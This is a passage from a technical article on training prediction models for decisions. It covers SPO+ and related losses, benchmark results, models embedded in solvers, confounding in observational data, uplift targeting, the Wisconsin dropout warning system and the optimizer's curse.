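For the first forecast, 2ŷ − y is (13, 10), and the solver picks route 2. The subgradient is 2 × [(1, 0) − (0, 1)] = (2, −2). With a step size of 0.25, training lowers the value for route 1 and raises the value for route 2 by 0.5 each, giving (11, 11.5). The driver now takes route 1, the regret falls from 2 to 0, and the SPO+ loss falls from 3 to 1. A second step gives (10.5, 12) and a loss of 0. In a real model, each step changes parameters that all cases share, so correcting one forecast also changes others.

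Each training step calls the solver only once for each case it uses, because the truly best actions can be computed in advance. SPO+ is also convex in the forecast, so when training a linear model, any locally best solution is also the best overall. If the constraints are linear too, Elmachtoub and Grigas write the whole training task as one large linear programme, which is practical for small and medium-sized problems.

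They also prove that minimising SPO+ minimises expected regret under ideal conditions: unlimited data, a model that can take any form, costs that vary continuously and symmetrically around their mean, and a single best action for the mean costs. Minimising squared error does the same under these conditions, so this result gives no reason to prefer SPO+.

In practice, training only gets close to the minimum SPO+ loss. Liu and Grigas (2021), in *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method*, work out how close it must get to guarantee a given limit on excess regret. Under their assumptions, dividing that limit by ten requires dividing the excess SPO+ loss by about a hundred when the set of permitted actions has flat sides, but only by about ten when its boundary is smoothly curved.

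### Other ways to train for decisions

Other methods differentiate the solver's optimality conditions, the equations that hold at the best action. They apply most directly when the objective is curved, because the best action then shifts gradually as the forecast changes. Lee, Jin and Lee (2026) prove in *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* that, under standard conditions, the gradient of the regret is the forecast error with the parts that cannot affect the decision removed and the rest rescaled for curvature. In the two-route example, the first forecast is 1.5 minutes too high for route 1 and 1 minute too low for route 2. Removing the error of 0.25 common to both routes, which does not affect the choice, leaves errors of 1.25 and −1.25, so training lowers the first forecast and raises the second.

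The objective in a choice between routes has no curvature, so these methods first add a small quadratic term to it. For each training case, they call the solver and also solve a system of linear equations. PEAR, the method Lee and colleagues propose, keeps this system small by including only the constraints that currently limit the action.

Random perturbation adds noise to the forecast and leaves the solver unchanged. Suppose the computer adds a random amount, spread evenly between −2 and 2 minutes, to the 11-minute forecast for route 2. Route 1 then looks faster in 37.5 per cent of draws, and the average regret is 1.25 minutes. If the forecast for route 1 falls from 11.5 to 11.4 minutes, that share rises to 40 per cent and the average regret falls to 1.2 minutes. The average regret therefore has a slope, although the regret in any single draw does not. The method requires a solver call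 for every draw, and the slope it gives is for a smoothed version of the problem.

With a learned loss, much of the solving happens before the prediction model is trained. Liu describes a method by Shah and colleagues that computes the regret of various trial forecasts for each training case, then fits a simple convex formula to the results. Training uses that formula in place of the solver. A later version learns how the formula depends on the features, so that cases can share information. Other researchers train a neural network to imitate the solver. This saves time when the same kind of problem recurs, but the network's errors then affect the training of the prediction model.

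Wan and Liu (2026), in *A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize*, remove the solver from training altogether. They start from two facts about linear costs. Multiplying every forecast by the same positive number does not change the decision, and multiplying every true cost by a number multiplies the regret by that number. Their loss, called WISE, therefore rescales each list of true costs to length 1 and gives more weight to cases with large costs:

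$$\ell_{\text{WISE}}(\hat y,y)=\lVert y\rVert\cdot\left\lVert \hat y-\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}\right\rVert^2,$$

where ‖y‖ is the length of y, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This takes about as much computing as squared error. However, the formula contains no information about the constraints. If we also rescale the two forecasts for the routes to length 1, (11.5, 11) has a WISE loss of about 0.2 and (2, 20) has one of about 5.4. WISE therefore favours the forecast that picks the slower route, as squared error does.

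### Results on simulated problems

Elmachtoub and Grigas tested SPO+ on trips across a five-by-five grid with 40 road segments. They generated the cost of each segment from five features, using polynomials of degree 1 to 8, and trained linear models on 100, 1,000 or 5,000 cases. The higher the degree, the less well a linear model fits the costs. They repeated each setting 50 times with new data and measured regret on 10,000 further cases.

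At degrees 1 and 2, SPO+ and squared error gave similar results, with squared error slightly better when the costs were noisy. At higher degrees SPO+ was generally best. The main exception was a random forest trained on 5,000 cases, which did about as well as the linear SPO+ model. A random forest can fit curved relationships, so with enough data a more flexible model helped as much as a different loss. A simulated portfolio with 50 assets showed a similar pattern, but SPO+ did better only at higher degrees.

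Many more methods have appeared since. Mandi, Kotary and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Focused Learning: Foundations, State of the Art, Benchmark and Future Opportunities*, compared eleven of them on seven problems and published the code. In 2026, Lee and colleagues used the grid problem again, with 1,000 training cases, linear models and no noise. The table gives regret as a percentage of the lowest possible cost, averaged over five runs.

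| Training method | Regret at degree 2 | Regret at degree 8 | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.14 | 15.4 | 6–9 |
| SPO+ | 0.12 | 4.4 | 42–49 |
| Random perturbation (PFYL) | 0.18 | 5.2 | 48–75 |
| Comparing the solver's answers at two forecasts (DBB) | 0.51 | 14.8 | 85–139 |
| Comparing the best route with its neighbours (LAVA) | 0.10 | 6.2 | 38–45 |
| Optimality conditions (PEAR) | 0.10 | 4.2 | 24–38 |

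At degree 2, training on squared error gives regret almost as low as any other method and is several times faster. At degree 8, SPO+ and PEAR reduce regret by more than two-thirds compared with squared error, but DBB barely reduces it. Noise makes the advantage of SPO+ and PEAR smaller. When random factors changed each cost by up to 50 per cent at degree 8, regret was 20.7 per cent with squared error, 10.5 per cent with SPO+ and 10.4 per cent with PEAR.

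The solver takes up a larger share of the computation as the problem gets harder. Lee and colleagues also tested a knapsack problem, in which the solver picks the most valuable set from 100 items without exceeding a capacity. SPO+ training reached the ten-minute limit at every degree, but still cut regret at degree 8 from 2.3 to 0.8 per cent. On the grid, Wan and Liu found that WISE trained 4 to 100 times faster than the decision-focused methods they compared it with. Its regret was lower than theirs when a linear model was nearly right, and competitive otherwise.

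A model trained on squared error can also learn faster when its form is right. Wan and Liu cite a proof of this by Hu and colleagues for problems with linear costs. Training on regret can be slower because it uses only part of the data. In the two-route example, every forecast that puts route 1 first has a regret of zero, so the regret reflects the order of the two times but not their values. Squared error uses both values. Ignoring some information helps when a simple model must be wrong somewhere, because training can then focus on the decision, but it slows learning when the model can represent the truth.

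A model trained for one decision may also do badly when the decision changes. Lee and colleagues trained models on the grid, then swapped the start and the destination. Regret rose sharply for the existing decision-focused methods. Models trained with squared error held up best, probably because they had learned the cost of every segment and not only of those that mattered for the original trip. However, their performance worsened more when the researchers tightened the capacity in the knapsack problem than it had on the grid. An organisation whose rules change often should therefore test a decision-focused model under several sets of constraints before relying on it.

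### Results on real portfolios

Investing is a good test because price records show what every asset earned, including those the investor did not buy. Lee and colleagues used shares in the S&P 100, an index of large American companies, from 2010 to 2024. Their models forecast returns over the next 21 trading days, and a solver then chose a portfolio that balanced return against risk, with a charge of 0.1 per cent on trades.

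| Training method | Regret (%) | Annual return (%) | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 90.8 ± 2.1 | 37.5 ± 6.2 | 33 |
| Optimality conditions, QPTH software | 87.9 ± 7.3 | 47.9 ± 27.0 | 148 |
| Optimality conditions, CvxpyLayers software | 87.4 ± 7.4 | 47.4 ± 22.7 | 322 |
| Optimality conditions, PEAR | 85.4 ± 6.9 | 58.8 ± 19.5 | 122 |

PEAR's average return was 21 percentage points higher than squared error's, but its regret was only about 5 points lower, a difference smaller than the variation among its five runs. The cumulative returns imply a test period of only about two years. Every method had a regret above 85 per cent, so even the best fell far short of what perfect foresight would have achieved.

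Wang and Hasuike (2026), in *Smart Predict-then-Optimize Paradigm for Portfolio Optimization in Real Markets*, covered a longer period, trading American exchange-traded funds from 2016 to 2024. They retrained linear models every month on the previous year's data and charged 0.5 per cent on trades. SPO+ earned 14.05 per cent a year, against 9.00 per cent for predict-then-optimise. It was also riskier, with a volatility of 19.1 per cent against 14.8. Its Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk, was 0.79 against 0.66.

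Other versions did worse. Adding the trading fee to the objective reduced the SPO+ return to 10.54 per cent, and adding a penalty for concentrated portfolios as well reduced it to 7.69 per cent. Two neural networks that produced portfolios directly, without a solver, earned 4.11 and 1.32 per cent. Four of the seven decision-focused versions earned less than predict-then-optimise. Wang and Hasuike report no margins of error and tested every strategy on the same nine years of prices, so the lead of the best version may partly be luck.

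Fewer studies have tested decision-focused learning outside simulations and historical data. One was a field trial in maternal health by Verma and colleagues in 2023.

### Uncertain constraints and unreliable features

So far the forecasts have affected only the objective. When a forecast appears in a constraint, a mistake can make the plan impossible to carry out. Squared error penalises overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally, but if a courier underestimates the weight of some parcels, the van may be overloaded, while an overestimate only leaves some capacity unused.

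*Feasibility-Aware Decision-Focused Learning for Predicting Parameters in the Constraints* (Mandi, Berden and colleagues, 2025) combines two losses to deal with this. The first penalises forecasts that lead to a plan that breaks the true constraints. The second penalises forecasts that would rule out the plan that is actually best. Either loss is harmful alone, since the first could teach the model to forecast so little room in the van that the courier packs nothing, and the second could teach it to forecast so much room that everything seems to fit. A weight between 0 and 1 balances the two, and higher values put more emphasis on plans that satisfy the true constraints.

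The tests used knapsack problems with 50 items and three capacity limits, and a problem in which a factory buys ore from ten suppliers to make brass without knowing exactly how much copper and zinc each ore contains. The table shows how often the plans broke a true constraint.

| Unknown quantity | Squared error | Combined loss, weight 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the items | 33% | 6% |
| Capacities of the knapsack | 60% | 4% |
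| Metal content of the ore | 53% | 18% |

The plans that worked had higher regret under the combined loss, so the planner gets more reliable but less profitable plans. Regret alone would be misleading because Mandi and colleagues can calculate it only for plans that satisfy the true constraints. A method could have low regret on the few plans that work while most of its plans fail.

The features may be unreliable too. In *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize*, Caunhye, Lu and Martin-Barragan (2026) give the examples of patients who misreport whether they take their medicine and poverty data that are out of date when a disaster strikes. They train the model with robust optimisation so that its regret is low even under the worst feature errors within a chosen range. Their version of SPO+ remains convex, and it improved both the decisions and the stability of training in tests on a network problem.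 They also derive necessary conditions for the robust version to do better than the ordinary one.

Wang and Hasuike instead trained one model to withstand errors of up to 10 per cent in each forecast return. In 2020, when markets crashed at the start of the pandemic, its largest fall from a peak was 9.6 per cent, compared with 30.2 per cent for predict-then-optimise. In the rising market of 2024 it earned 9.4 per cent, while predict-then-optimise earned 15.1 per cent. Over the whole period it earned 8.09 per cent a year, compared with 9.00 per cent for predict-then-optimise.

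### The assumption that decisions do not change the data

All these methods assume the decisions do not change the data. In Liu's formal statement, features and costs come from an unknown but fixed distribution. The standard SPO and SPO+ calculations also need the cost of every action in the training data, including actions nobody took. Share prices usually provide this, but records of refugee placement do not, since each person went to only one place.

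In the two-route example, the calculation assumes that route 1 will still take 10 minutes after a navigation service starts recommending it. If thousands of drivers follow the recommendation and the trip slows to 15 minutes, a model with zero regret on its training data will send them all down the slower route. Further training on the old records would not correct this, because every loss in this section compares forecasts with costs recorded before the service made the recommendation.

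## Predicting an outcome and predicting the effect of an action

When an action changes the outcome, as price changes sales, the forecast has to depend on the action. The usual approach is to include past actions as inputs to the prediction model, which then predicts an outcome for any combination of case and action. A solver can then search for the action with the best predicted outcome. It may choose an action unlike any in the records, for which the model is unreliable. Even for familiar actions, the prediction may reflect which cases usually received the action rather than the action's effect on them.

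### Placing a prediction model inside a solver

Maragno, Wiberg and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning*, give a general recipe for this search. Let x be the features of the case, z the action and h the trained model. The solver works on the problem

$$\min_{z,\,\hat y}\; c(z,\hat y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat y=h(z,x),\quad g(z,\hat y)\le 0,\quad z\in T(x).$$

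The model h is a fixed formula by this point. The predicted outcome ŷ can appear in the cost c, in the limits g, or in both. A hospital might look for the drug doses with the longest predicted survival among those that keep predicted side effects below a limit. T(x) is the trust region, the set of actions for which the planner trusts the model.

Standard solvers need h written as linear equations and inequalities, with some variables restricted to 0 or 1. Suppose an umbrella shop has tried many prices at random in rainy weeks, and a decision tree fitted to its records sorts those weeks into three groups.

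| Price p (francs) | Forecast sales |
|---|---|
| 4 to 8 | 140 |
| 8 to 14 | 90 |
| 14 to 20 | 30 |

The planner adds one 0–1 variable for each group:

$$u_1+u_2+u_3=1,\qquad 4u_1+8u_2+14u_3\le p\le 8u_1+14u_2+20u_3,\qquad \hat y=140u_1+90u_2+30u_3.$$

Setting u<sub>2</sub> to 1 forces the price into the middle range and the forecast to 90. The forecast is constant within each range, so the highest price in each range gives the most predicted revenue. The solver compares 8 × 140 = 1,120 francs, 14 × 90 = 1,260 francs and 20 × 30 = 600 francs, and recommends 14 francs. If true demand is 200 − 10 × price, the shop sells only 60 umbrellas at that price and takes 840 francs, while a price of 10 francs would bring in 1,000. The tree is right on average within each range, but the solver has picked the price in the middle range at which the forecast most exceeds true demand.

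A random forest averages the forecasts of many trees, so the solver needs a set of these constraints for every tree. A common type of neural network consists of units that each compute a weighted sum a of their inputs and pass on v = max(0, a). One 0–1 variable u and a sufficiently large number M encode each unit:

$$v\ge a,\qquad v\ge 0,\qquad v\le a+M(1-u),\qquad v\le Mu.$$

When u is 1, these conditions force v to equal a, and when u is 0 they force v to be zero.

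### Keeping the search near past data

The best plan often lies at the edge of what the constraints permit, where there may be little data. Maragno and colleagues measured the resulting errors on a food aid problem for Syria. The solver had to find the cheapest basket of 25 foods that met nutritional needs and scored at least 0.5 for palatability on a scale from 0 to 1. The training data were 121,589 simulated baskets, scored with a formula based on suggestions from World Food Programme experts, so the researchers could calculate the true score of any basket the solver chose. The table gives the mean squared error of three of their models.

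| Prediction model | Validation data | Solver's baskets | Solver's baskets, with trust region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.046 | 0.256 | 0.042 |
| Gradient boosting (a sum of many small trees) | 0.006 | 0.250 | 0.017 |
| Neural network | 0.001 | 0.055 | 0.001 |

A mean squared error of 0.25 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.5. A basket that only just meets the required score of 0.5 according to the gradient boosting model could therefore be inedible. The error on the validation data did not show this.

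The trust region in this test was the convex hull of the data, so every basket had to be a weighted average of past baskets. This slowed the search, and with gradient boosting the average time rose from half a second to a minute. A weighted average can also fall in a gap between two clusters of past cases, so Maragno and colleagues suggest dividing the data into clusters and searching each one separately. *Constraint Learning to Define Trust Regions in Predictive-Model Embedded Optimization* (Shi, Emadikhiav and colleagues, 2022) compared several ways of drawing the boundary. The method with the best solutions and the shortest computing time used isolation forests, which identify unusual points by how few random splits it takes to separate them from the rest.

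Planners can also require several models to agree. Maragno and colleagues took 1,000 of the baskets and trained 25 trees, each on a different random sample of them. Requiring all 25 trees, rather than half, to predict a score of at least 0.5 raised true palatability by 11.3 per cent and cost by 2.5 per cent. *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025) uses conformal prediction to guarantee that plans meet learned constraints with a chosen probability. This method sets a safety margin from a model's errors on held-out cases.

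### A hospital with 200 patients

A trust region doesn't help when the recorded outcomes reflect both the effect of an action and the reasons for choosing it. In an invented example, a hospital has treated half of its 200 patients, mostly the severe cases.

| | Treated | Recovered | Untreated | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80 | 40 (50%) | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| Mild | 20 | 19 (95%) | 80 | 68 (85%) |
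| All | 100 | 59 (59%) | 100 | 76 (76%) |

Treatment raises the chance of recovery by 10 percentage points in both groups. However, a model that omits severity predicts recovery rates of 59 per cent with treatment and 76 per cent without it, so the solver recommends treating nobody. If the hospital follows this advice with similar patients, 62.5 per cent will recover (the average of 40 and 85), compared with 72.5 per cent if it treated everybody. Records of two million patients in the same proportions would lead to the same mistake.

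The model has estimated E[Y | Z = z], the average outcome among patients who received action z. The decision requires E[Y(z)], where Y(z) is the outcome a patient would have under action z, whether or not the patient received it. The two differ here because of confounding, which arises when something affects both the action and the outcome. Severity made doctors more likely to treat and patients less likely to recover. Writing 1 for treatment and 0 for no treatment, we can split the difference between the two recovery rates into two parts:

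$$\underbrace{\mathbb E[Y\mid Z{=}1]-\mathbb E[Y\mid Z{=}0]}_{59-76\,=\,-17}=\underbrace{\mathbb E[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid Z{=}1]}_{+10}+\underbrace{\mathbb E[Y(0)\mid Z{=}1]-\mathbb E[Y(0)\mid Z{=}0]}_{49-76\,=\,-27}.$$

Treatment raised the recovery rate of the treated patients by 10 percentage points. Without it, 49 per cent of them would have recovered, compared with 76 per cent of the patients the hospital left untreated. This 27-point gap is entirely due to a larger share of the treated patients being severe cases.

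If the records include severity S, an analyst can remove the confounding by comparing patients of equal severity and then averaging over the whole population:

$$\mathbb E[Y(z)]=\sum_s P(S=s)\;\mathbb E[Y\mid Z=z,\,S=s].$$

### When past records reveal an effect

This correction depends on several assumptions, including that the records contain every important common cause of the action and the outcome. If the doctors judged severity by how ill a patient looked and never wrote it down, the hospital could not recover the treatment's effect by comparing similar patients in these records. No one can tell from the data alone whether such a cause is missing. Adjusting for every available feature isn't safe either. A patient's temperature the day after treatment may already reflect part of the benefit, so comparing only patients with the same temperature would hide that part.

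Every kind of patient must also have had some chance of receiving each action, a condition called overlap. If doctors had treated every severe case, the records would not show how severe cases do without treatment. The calculation also assumes that one person's treatment does not change another person's outcome. This assumption fails when refugees placed in the same town compete for jobs. Choosing actions at random removes confounding and can guarantee overlap, but one person's treatment can still affect another's outcome.

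A project on pneumonia in the mid-1990s shows how a lack of overlap could lead to harm. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that the project aimed to predict which patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One model learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well. If hospitals had used the prediction to send these patients home, the patients would have lost the care that had kept their death rate low.

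Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, but the researchers judged them too risky to use on patients. They could have corrected the asthma pattern but had no easy way to find others like it. They instead chose logistic regression, where an analyst can see and change the weight on asthma.

Caruana and colleagues later fitted a more accurate but still readable model, a sum of separate curves for single features and a few pairs of features. Their data covered 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86 per cent died. The model again associated asthma with lower risk. It also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk, perhaps because those patients also got earlier or more intensive care. An analyst can delete or redraw such a curve, but the new curve then depends on medical judgement, because the records contain little information about what happens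 to patients with asthma who go home. Testing the original model on more patients from the same hospitals would not reveal the problem, because those patients received the same care.

Past prices raise similar difficulties. Suppose the umbrella shop charges 5 francs in dry weeks and sells 50 umbrellas, and charges 10 francs in rainy weeks and sells 100. A straight line fitted to price and sales alone predicts 10 more sales for every extra franc. If the shop permits prices up to 18 francs, the solver selects 18, where the line predicts 180 sales. But if demand is 200 − 10 × price in rainy weeks and 100 − 10 × price in dry ones, the shop will sell 20 umbrellas in a rainy week and none in a dry one. Restricting the search to past prices would set the price at 10 francs every week, and the shop would still sell nothing in dry weeks. Adding the weather to the model does not solve the problem,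 because the shop has charged only one price in each kind of weather.

Companies often have no better data than this and maximise predicted revenue anyway. *The Power and Limits of Predictive Approaches to Observational Data-Driven Optimization* (Kallus and Bertsimas, 2023) studies how much revenue they lose as a result. Only the revenue at the chosen price matters, so a wrong estimate of the demand curve can still lead to a good price. For example, if the shop estimates demand in rainy weeks as 220 − 10 × price, it will charge 11 francs instead of 10 and earn 990 francs instead of 1,000. Kallus and Bertsimas prove limits on such losses that hold even when the data cannot identify the best price. They also develop a statistical test for whether a price chosen this way achieves the best revenue, and apply it to interest rates. They conclude that the predictive approach can work well in practice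 but has critical limitations.

In medicine, an unrecorded cause of the outcome can bias both the recommended treatment and the evaluation of it. Maragno and colleagues used their method to design chemotherapy for advanced stomach cancer, assuming no unobserved confounding. Their data came from 495 groups of patients in clinical trials between 1979 and 2012. They trained models on trials up to 2008, then used them to choose drugs and doses for the later groups. A second set of models, fitted to all the trials, predicted survival of 12.1 months under the recommended treatments and 10.9 months under the treatments the patients had actually received. If healthier patients tended to receive certain drugs, and the records did not fully capture their health, both sets of models could overstate the benefit of those drugs.

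### Choosing people by how much they would gain

Companies often send special offers to the customers most likely to leave. But an offer is worth sending only if it changes what the customer does. Marketers call this change uplift, and statisticians call its average for people with features x the conditional average treatment effect:

$$\tau(x)=\mathbb E[\,Y(1)-Y(0)\mid X=x\,].$$

Take a company with 1,000 customers in each of three groups and enough money for 1,000 offers (the numbers are invented).

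| Group | Leave without an offer | Leave with an offer | Customers kept by 1,000 offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unhappy | 40% | 42% | −20 |
| Undecided | 20% | 10% | 100 |
| Loyal | 5% | 5% | 0 |

If the company ranks customers by risk, it sends every offer to the unhappy group and loses 20 more customers than if it had done nothing. If it ranks them by uplift, it sends the offers to the undecided group and keeps 100 customers.

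Offers can drive customers away. *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations* describes an experiment in which a company advised some customers to switch to the pricing plan that would cost them least. Over the next three months, 10 per cent of those customers left, compared with 6 per cent of a control group.

Eva Ascarza of Harvard Business School ran two field experiments on targeting. A membership organisation in North America added a gift to some of its renewal letters, and a mobile phone company in the Middle East texted some customers an offer of extra credit. According to the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award for Retention Futility*, Ascarza's method starts with a pilot that gives the offer to customers chosen at random. A random forest then estimates how the effect depends on customers' features, and the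 company sends the offer to the remaining customers with the largest estimated effects. Targeting by effect instead of risk of leaving reduced the share of customers who left by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points. In some cases, targeting the customers most likely to leave increased the number who left. The comparison uses data from the experiments to calculate what each way of targeting would have achieved, and the same method works for other policies.

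Companies may care more about profit than about how many customers they keep. Rotterdam School of Management describes a method that estimates how much more customers would spend, and how much longer they would stay, if they got an offer. It uses these estimates to choose whom to target and how many, and it significantly increased profits in two field experiments.

### Learning the policy directly

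A company can also skip the estimate of each customer's effect and learn from the pilot who should get the offer. Let Z<sub>i</sub> be 1 if customer i received the offer and 0 otherwise, let p be the probability of receiving it, and let Y<sub>i</sub> be 1 if the customer stayed. Each customer gets the score

$$\Gamma_i = Y_i\left(\frac{Z_i}{p}-\frac{1-Z_i}{1-p}\right).$$

When chance decides who gets the offer, the average score among customers with the same features equals the average effect, apart from sampling error. The company then looks for the policy π, which is 1 for customers who should get the offer and 0 for the others, with the highest total:

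$$\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\sum_i \pi(x_i)\,\Gamma_i .$$

Π is the set of policies the company is willing to use, such as short decision trees. If offers cost money, the company can express Y in francs and subtract the cost from each score.

Suppose the pilot includes 200 customers from each group in the table, and half of each group receive the offer. With p = 1/2, each customer who stays scores 2 with the offer and −2 without it, and each customer who leaves scores 0. If the results match the table, 90 undecided customers stay with the offer and 80 stay without it, so the group's total is 180 − 160 = 20. The unhappy group's total is −4, and the loyal group's is 0. A policy of sending the offer only to undecided customers therefore scores 20, while sending it to everyone scores 16.

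Like decision-focused learning, this method is designed to make the right choice, so errors in the estimated effects matter only if they change who gets the offer. But a policy trained for one goal is of little use to people who disagree about the goal. *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* (Zezulka and Genin, 2025) therefore argues that public agencies should predict the outcome under each possible action. An official who wants to help the worst-off and one who wants the most jobs for the money could then use the same predictions to compare their plans.

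### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

Many public services rank people by risk without estimating what their help achieves. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin used its Dropout Early Warning System to predict whether pupils would finish high school on time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) studied the system's scores for about 215,000 eighth-grade pupils. Nearly 97 per cent of pupils labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83 per cent of the moderate-risk group and fewer than 70 per cent of the high-risk group.

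The ranking was less consistent across groups. White pupils with a predicted chance of graduating of around 35 per cent and non-White pupils with a predicted chance of around 60 per cent both graduated at a rate of 80 per cent. A school that started with the lowest predicted chances would therefore have reached White pupils before non-White pupils at the same risk.

Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the warnings helped by comparing pupils just on either side of the cutoff for the high-risk label. These pupils were nearly identical except for the label, so a jump in graduation rates at the cutoff would be an effect of the label and the help that followed. They estimate that the high-risk label, compared with the moderate one, raised the chance of graduating on time by 4.8 percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −2 to 11.6 points, so the label may have had no effect.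 The estimate also applies only to pupils near the cutoff, not to those at the highest risk.

A large benefit would have depended on what schools did with the warnings. The state advised them to start with high-risk pupils, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the state gave no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores and did not systematically record what help pupils received. Perdomo and colleagues also describe a randomised trial of an early warning system in 73 schools in three Midwestern states. After a year, the system had slightly reduced chronic absence but had no effect on the other outcomes measured, such as suspensions and low grades.

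They then asked whether the state needed individual scores. They trained one model on all the features and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as average test scores and local incomes. Each model selected the 11 per cent of pupils with the lowest predicted chance of graduating. Of the pupils the full model selected, 61 per cent graduated on time, compared with 68 per cent of those the simpler model selected. If extra help adds 5 points to the chance of graduating for any pupil whose chance starts well below 95 per cent, then helping 1,000 pupils from either group produces 50 more graduates, and a more accurate ranking would not increase that number.

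This argument assumes that the help works equally well for both groups. Perdomo and colleagues found no sign of large differences in the effect between groups of pupils, but their estimates were imprecise. The simpler method also misses struggling pupils at good schools. About 10 per cent of all pupils in the test data had less than a 90 per cent chance of graduating according to the full model but were not selected by the simpler method.

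### When ranking by risk is enough

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) criticise systems that make decisions about people by predicting their future. The first of the seven flaws they list is that a correct prediction may not lead to a good decision, partly because the decision can change the outcome. For example, a judge who sets higher bail for a defendant likely to reoffend may make reoffending more likely. They argue that such systems should be presumed illegitimate unless their developers show how they avoid these flaws.

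Ranking by risk can work well if the effect of the action is known and grows with risk. Suppose a treatment prevents a quarter of deaths in every group. It lowers a risk of 40 per cent by 10 percentage points and a risk of 8 per cent by only 2, so ranking patients by risk also ranks them by benefit. If the action instead lowers everyone's risk by the same number of points, choosing the people at highest risk does as much good as any other choice, and a society may prefer it because they are worst off. In both cases, the ranking has to use each person's risk without the action. The pneumonia model did not meet this condition because its predictions for patients with asthma already included the benefit of intensive care.

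Job training in Switzerland seems to fit these conditions. Zezulka and Genin describe their earlier finding that workers at the highest risk of long-term unemployment tend to benefit most from training programmes. Giving these workers priority would therefore narrow the gap between men and women without raising long-term unemployment overall. In the past, they were less likely to get places on the most effective programmes. A prediction of risk alone could not have shown that they would benefit most, so the case for ranking by risk depends on an estimate of the training's effects.

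A phone company's experiment in *Target the Ego or Target the Group* gives weaker support. The company called a random subset of customers who were likely to leave, which reduced the share who left by 1.9 percentage points, from 17.2 per cent. This comparison doesn't show whether calling customers at lower risk would have reduced departures more.

Effects are also harder to estimate than risks. If about 20 per cent of 200 customers leave, the standard error of the estimated rate (its typical chance error) is about 2.8 percentage points. If the company gives half of them an offer and compares the two halves, the standard error of the difference is about 5.7 points. The company needs about four times as many customers to estimate the effect as precisely as the risk, and the effect is usually much smaller than the risk. With a small pilot, ranking customers by risk may keep more of them than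 ranking by a noisy estimate of uplift, if there is good reason to expect larger effects at higher risk.

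## Why the best-looking action disappoints, and how to measure its real value

A company that sends offers to the customers with the highest estimated uplift will usually keep fewer of them than it expected. Some customers have high estimates because offers work on them, others because of chance errors in the pilot. The same thing happens whenever somebody picks the highest of several uncertain estimates, even if each estimate is right on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave the problem its name. The older name, winner's curse, comes from auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize.

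### How large the overestimate is

Suppose three options are all worth zero, but the planner doesn't know this and has to estimate their values. Each estimate has an independent error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Any single estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, but the highest of the three is too low only if all three are, which happens one time in eight.

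To find the average of the highest estimate, let F(v) be the probability that one estimate is at most v, and f(v) its density. All three are at most v with probability F(v)³, so the highest has density 3F(v)²f(v), and its mean is

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} v\cdot 3F(v)^2 f(v)\,\mathrm{d}v=\frac{3}{2\sqrt{\pi}}\approx 0.85.$$

The planner expects 0.85 and gets zero. With more options, the highest estimate is more likely to contain a large error. The table gives Smith and Winkler's results for up to ten equal options, as reproduced in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019). The figure for 30 options comes from a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

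| Number of options | Average overestimate, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 30 | about 2 |

The overestimate is also proportional to the size of the errors. If ten training programmes work equally well, and a city estimates each one's effect with a standard error of 5 percentage points, the best-looking programme will seem 7.7 points better than it is, on average.

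The options don't have to be equal, and the errors don't have to be normal. Let v<sub>i</sub> be the true value of option i and V<sub>i</sub> an estimate that is right on average. Let s be the option with the highest estimate and b the option that is truly best. Then

$$V_s-v_s\;\ge\;V_s-v_b\;\ge\;V_b-v_b.$$

The first step holds because no option is worth more than b, and the second holds because no estimate is higher than V<sub>s</sub>. The last term averages zero, so the first term averages zero or more.

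The overestimate shrinks when one option is clearly better than the others, because the planner then usually picks it regardless of errors in the estimates. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ. Their original figures for the overestimate were too low because of a simulation mistake, so the table uses their 2007 correction.

| Gap Δ between options | Average overestimate | Chance of picking the best |
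|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

At a gap of 1, the original paper gave 0.22 instead of the correct 0.54. The overestimate therefore remains substantial even when the differences between options are fairly large.

Errors common to all options do less harm. If an oil company compares several ways to develop the same field, a wrong estimate of the oil in the ground raises or lowers every plan's estimated value together. It doesn't affect which plan looks best, so it doesn't make the chosen plan look too good on average.

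A policy involves many small choices, and averaging over them doesn't remove the bias. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, describes a decision tree in which a planner picks the better-looking of two options in each of many situations, then averages the estimated payoffs. The average is too high because every choice favours the option whose error is more favourable. Suppose 1,000 refugees could each go to either of two towns that are equally good for them, and every estimate has an independent error of 10 percentage points. A solver that picks the better-looking town for each person will predict a gain of about 5.6 points. It will predict nearly the same gain for the next 1,000 people, although the true gain is zero both times.

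### Shrinking estimates towards the average

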